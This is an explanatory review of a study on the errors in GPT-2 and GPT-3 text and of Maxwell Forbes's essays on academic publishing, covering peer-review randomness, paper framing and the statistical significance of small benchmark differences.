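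- **Factual errors:** bad maths, false encyclopedic facts (such as Justin Trudeau being prime minister of Japan) and violations of commonsense (such as having a dress made at a spa).
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon and claims that a reader would need to look up.

For the main study, workers saw the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph that continued it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the paragraph. They marked the smallest span of text that contained each problem, chose its type and severity, and gave a reason. Ten people annotated each paragraph, because the pilots had shown that a single worker would miss most errors. Altogether they marked more than 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs.

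Larger models made fewer encyclopedic and commonsense errors and were less often incoherent. GPT-3 was not clearly better than GPT-2 at grammar, sticking to the prompt or maths, though later models improved greatly at maths. Unexpectedly, the smallest model contradicted itself less than most of the others. Dou and colleagues think its text was so incoherent that it rarely made a claim clear enough to contradict.

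The rule for picking tokens also mattered a great deal. When GPT-3 always took the most likely token, its text had more errors than text from a GPT-2 model less than a hundredth of its size. But when the group added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared, the same rule produced fewer errors than any other GPT-3 setting they tried. This qualifies the lesson of the earlier paper. At least for a single paragraph of news, the problem with choosing the most likely words seems to have been mostly repetition, which a penalty could fix without random sampling.

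With this setting, GPT-3 seemed to make as few errors as human journalists. One of the researchers then reread 160 of the marked errors, half from GPT-3 and half from the human articles. From this, the group estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% in the human text, so the journalists had made far fewer real errors. These percentages depend on one person's careful reading, but the difference between them is large.

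They also suggest that lay judges become less reliable as the writing improves, because there are fewer real errors and false alarms start to outnumber them. Workers found it especially hard to agree on commonsense errors. One worker's marks covered only about 2% of the text that the other nine marked as violating commonsense, compared with 35% for redundancy.

Workers also had instructions not to look anything up. If a model invented a plausible official or statistic, workers could only mark it as something to check. Dou and colleagues left those marks out of the error totals, so a made-up fact could mislead readers without counting as an error.

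## Essays on how research is done and published

Forbes also judges research papers by what they do for their readers. In January 2025 he began The PhD Metagame, a series of essays on his site about the unwritten rules of an academic career. It had eight parts by April 2026.

In the first, *Your Paper Is an Ad*, dated 10 January 2025, Forbes argues that a paper mainly advertises an idea. Eight pages can't explore a good idea fully, and it takes several teams many attempts to understand anything well. So a paper succeeds if it gets those teams interested, even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong, which he says happens often. He therefore tells students to cut the negative results, caveats and weaknesses that would obscure the story, though he admits this feels like a crime.

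The premises seem right, but they don't justify leaving weaknesses out of a paper. Teams that want to test and extend an idea need to know where it failed. When stefanpie (2025) posted one of the later essays on Hacker News under the title *Getting a paper accepted*, a commenter complained that researchers don't share what didn't work, so someone else tries it and fails again. A long appendix would help, and Forbes says he started writing them.

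Two essays from later in 2025 are about talking to other researchers. *The Cursed Word "Interesting"* describes how people call each other's ideas "interesting" when they might mean anything from a small tweak to a new research direction. Telling someone that their idea already exists feels rude, so the misunderstanding continues. In *Your Advisor Has Five Impossible Jobs*, from 11 September, Forbes divides a professor's work into managing careers, raising money and publicity, choosing and packaging projects, giving technical guidance, and teaching. He suggests that students find out which of these their adviser is bad at and ask older students for help with those.

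### Two kinds of science

The second essay, *Don't Try to Reform Science*, was online by mid-March 2025. In it, Forbes distinguishes "Science 1", the attempt to find out how the world works, from "Science 2", the social practice through which people attempt it. He argues that the practice has to be social because researchers need training and salaries, have to tell each other about their work, and compete for limited money and jobs, so someone must judge who gets them. In *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025) similarly write that researchers publish both to spread knowledge and to establish their credentials, and that these goals often conflict.

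Forbes draws on a talk about academic writing by Larry McEnerney, who describes a field's knowledge as a conversation among insiders that leaves out any finding that doesn't interest them. Forbes thinks the hard sciences are a little fairer, because their insiders also agree on measurements and can't ignore a paper that does extremely well on them.

His example is BERT, the 2018 Google language model that he had tested for physical commonsense. He guesses that about 95% of papers in the field used it once it came out. Yet when it won the best paper award at the 2019 meeting of NAACL, a major NLP conference, the postdocs he talked to grumbled that it "just scaled some stuff up". Nobody had said this about ELMo, an earlier system that also owed part of its success to scale. Forbes suspects that they resented BERT partly because Google had developed it in secret, apart from university researchers,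 and then gave a poor talk about it.

This account is one person's memory of some conversations. ELMo also came from UW and AI2, so the people around Forbes may have had their own reasons to prefer it. BERT won the award and nearly everyone used it despite the grumbling, so the story is better evidence for the influence of measurements than of insiders' taste. Forbes adds that such breakthroughs are rare, so most students still have to win over the insiders.

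He concludes that students should not try to reform science during the PhD. They have no reputation yet, so nobody will listen, and the attempt will take time they need for research.

But if everyone follows this advice, the faults he describes may never go away. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* explains how research methods can get worse even if nobody cheats. Suppose universities hire people for publishing a lot, and people who publish a lot tend to be less careful. The less careful researchers then get the jobs and teach their methods to their students. By the time someone has the standing to change the system, they have already benefited from it. *The natural selection of bad science* adds that statisticians have issued guidelines for decades with little success, because the incentives still reward poor methods.

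Forbes replies that reformers need trust and experience, and that they get both by taking part in science as it is. He says obvious fixes often fail, and a beginner may not know that someone has already tried them. Other researchers give some support for this. Munafò and Davey Smith (2026), in *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?*, report that better methods, which should have made research more reliable, have in practice led to more poor-quality studies. In *Open Science 2.0*, Fiona Fidler recalls that when she finished her PhD almost 20 years earlier, many reformers expected journal editors' policies to solve the problem of misused statistics, a view she now finds naive.

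But Fidler's PhD was itself about statistical reform, and she later became the founding president of an association for open science, so at least one student gained the experience by working on reform. *Recommendations for empowering early career researchers to improve research culture and practice* describes others who run training, work with publishers on their policies or try to change how universities hire. These examples don't show how many people damaged their careers by trying, so Forbes may still be right about the typical student. In a Hacker News thread also titled *Don't Try to Reform Science* (2025), a commenter with a machine-learning PhD described reform as one of science's highest moral callings, but perhaps one for people who already have some security.

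### How much depends on the first page

In *How to Get Your Paper Accepted*, published on 10 April 2025, Forbes says that the first page accounts for around 80% of how good a paper seems, and that reviewers have mostly decided by the end of it. In his view, the remaining pages only have to avoid giving them a reason to reject the paper.

His evidence is the review history of Neural Naturalist, the system for describing differences between birds. In 2019, reviewers for the ACL conference scored the paper 2.5, 3 and 3 out of 5, and ACL rejected it. Forbes resubmitted it a week later to EMNLP, an equally prestigious conference, where it scored 4, 4.5 and 4.5 and was accepted.

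On the first page, he changed nearly everything:

- The title went from "Visually Grounded Comparative Language Generation", which could describe many projects, to "Neural Naturalist: Generating Fine-grained Image Comparisons".
- The abstract had opened with people's general ability to compare things. The new one opened with the bird dataset and quoted a few phrases from it.
- The main figure had shown two unrelated comparisons. The new one compared the same bird with two others, and its caption told readers what to conclude.
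- The introduction began with the problem instead of a pile of earlier research.

The text of the later pages stayed almost the same, but Forbes redrew the figures, added a table comparing his dataset with others, cut the sample outputs from nine to six and shortened the conclusion to three sentences. He and his co-authors also ran new experiments, adding baselines (simpler systems for comparison) and many ablations, in which researchers remove or change parts of a model to find out what each contributes.

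The second group of reviewers, who were probably different people, saw a more complete study as well as a better first page. A commenter in stefanpie's thread thought it just as likely that the new reviewers happened to like the paper more. Another asked how a single example could prove a cause.

Luck matters in peer review. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, looked at 882 papers that the NeurIPS conference had given to two separate committees in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of those that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. The bird paper probably had better odds than that even without changes, since a 3 at ACL meant "weak accept". *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*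 (2026) used reviews from 46 conferences and found that when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed only 61% of the time. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel concludes from this randomness, in *Throwback Thursday*, that if careers depend on the number of acceptances, the best strategy is to write many middling papers and resubmit them until they are accepted.

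Still, a rise of 1.5 points on a five-point scale is large, and the revision probably helped. The scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from page one.

There is also some evidence that a paper's appearance predicts whether it will be accepted. *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018) trained a neural network to judge computer-vision papers by their looks alone, and the network could reject half of the bad papers while losing only 0.4% of the good ones. *PaperScorer* (2026) argues that this evidence mixed a paper's looks with clues about its authors and where it appeared. Its own results suggest that looks do help with prediction, but its model could still read some of the text. A conference could test Forbes's claim directly by randomly assigning reviewers different first pages of the same paper. NeurIPS has already run two sets of reviews side by side.

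Forbes was thrilled by the new scores, then became more cynical because he felt the underlying research had not changed. He later decided that the revision had improved the science. Few people would ever use the dataset and nobody outside Google could use the model, so the paper was useful mostly for what readers learned from it, and they could learn more from a clearer version.

One Hacker News commenter replied that a student can make a mistake in the evaluation code and reviewers won't notice as long as the paper is clear. The objection is fair because clear writing also makes a wrong result more persuasive. Forbes asks readers to do good research before they polish it, but he isn't very worried about those who don't, because the result will be "another ignored paper". This seems too relaxed, since his advice is meant to stop people from ignoring papers.

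### Working systems and the bitter lesson

In the fourth essay, *Don't Make Things Actually Work*, also from 2025, Forbes warns students against trying to turn their research into something people can use. His example is a 2021 paper about a model that writes captions for videos. In its first figure, the speech recogniser transcribes San Marzano, a tomato used for pizza sauce, as "a Sun Horizontal tomato". The captions then include instructions to pour tomato paste, though the video uses sauce, and to put cheese on the dough instead of on the sauce.

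The paper doesn't mention any of these mistakes. Forbes was appalled when he first read it, but he now thinks the researchers were right to publish it as it was. To correct the captions, they would have needed better speech recognition, better object recognition, more precise verbs and a way to combine all of these, and each could be its own project. A real product needs even more work, because a system that is right 99% of the time still fails hundreds of times in tens of thousands of uses, and someone has to plan for those failures. Most of this work is hard to write up as a paper, so students who do it publish less. He says robotics students are especially prone to losing months or years this way.

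His other reason is the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. As Forbes explains it, AI improves more from additional computing power and data than from clever programming or human knowledge built in by hand. By 2025, general-purpose models had become so much better at captions that work on fixing the 2021 mistakes would have been irrelevant. His view had changed since 2019, when he called for new designs instead of more data.

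The bitter lesson doesn't really favour papers over working systems, because general models also overtook the specialised captioning model in the pizza paper. Its makers still got a publication, so Forbes's advice depends mostly on the argument about careers, which applies only where employers count papers. He also admits in a footnote that trends like the bitter lesson can take longer than a PhD. A student in 2021 could not have known whether better models would arrive in two years or ten. Forbes had built a working system himself, the voice-programmed robot, before his doctorate.

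### Small differences in results tables

Forbes had called for reform himself in an earlier essay, *A Modest Proposal*, in whose subtitle he asks researchers to stop lying to each other in their papers. It probably dates from 2020 or 2021, because he describes a 2020 paper as recent and mentions his field's move to a rolling review cycle. He was most likely still a student then.

He had been reviewing a paper that added a new component to an established model and compared the new model with two earlier systems on six metrics. He changed the scores to disguise the paper but kept the gaps between them. The table compares the new model with the better of the two earlier systems on each metric.

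| Score | Best earlier result | New model | Difference | The paper's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 0 | Better |
| 2 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0 | Better |
| 3 | 50.4 | 49.8 | -0.6 | Comparable |
| 4 | 62.9 | 62.5 | -0.4 | Comparable |
| 5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | +0.2 | Better |
| 6 | 140.8 | 140.9 | +0.1 | Better |

The paper counted a lead of 0.1 as a win but a deficit of 0.6 as a draw. The new model also didn't win on the score Forbes considered the best measure of quality. He concluded that the model was probably no different from the earlier ones, because gaps this small could easily be noise.

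A simple calculation supports him. The scores in his table aren't all percentages, but suppose that a model answers 62% of 1,000 independent questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary with a different set of questions, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. A lead of 0.1 points is a single question. To get the standard error itself down to 0.1 points, the test would need about 236,000 questions.

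Researchers can compare two models more precisely if both answer the same questions, because then only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose one model alone gets 11 questions right, the other alone gets 10, and they agree on the rest. The lead is still 0.1 points, and the standard error of the difference, though much smaller at about 0.46 points, is still far too large for the lead to mean anything.

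Forbes proposed that the field agree on which metrics matter most, so that researchers can't pick only the ones on which they win. He also wanted it to adopt error bars for every metric and agree on how large a difference must be before anyone may call a model "better". Standard evaluation software would do the calculations automatically so that people would report the results. He did not want conferences to reject papers for lacking a high score.

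Unlike ordinary guidelines, automatic error bars would not depend on people making an effort to follow them. But researchers would still be rewarded for having the highest number, and unless the field also agreed on which test to use, they could choose whichever one made a small lead look significant.

In April 2025, in a footnote to the essay on getting papers accepted, Forbes wrote that he hoped somebody had standardised such tests by then, but was sure nobody had. Some papers do report a margin of error, but it can mean different things. For example, the 61% agreement between reviewers in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* has a margin of 0.1 points, which comes from randomly swapping the order of the reviewers 1,000 times. It doesn't measure how the figure might change with a different sample of papers. A standard like the one Forbes proposed would have to specify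 which kind of uncertainty to report.

The earlier essay is partly compatible with his later advice. In both, he treats researchers as players in a game whose rules no individual sets, and he doesn't much blame those who wrote the misleading paper. A student can write one angry essay without giving up the PhD to reform science. If the software prints error bars for everyone, nobody has to hurt their career by being the only honest one.

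It is harder to reconcile with his advice to leave out caveats and weaknesses. A paper can report every number correctly and still mislead people by omitting results that weaken its argument. Forbes also did not always meet his own standard. In the accepted version of the bird paper, he bolded the higher numbers in the ablation table without testing whether the differences were significant, which he now calls "truly heinous".
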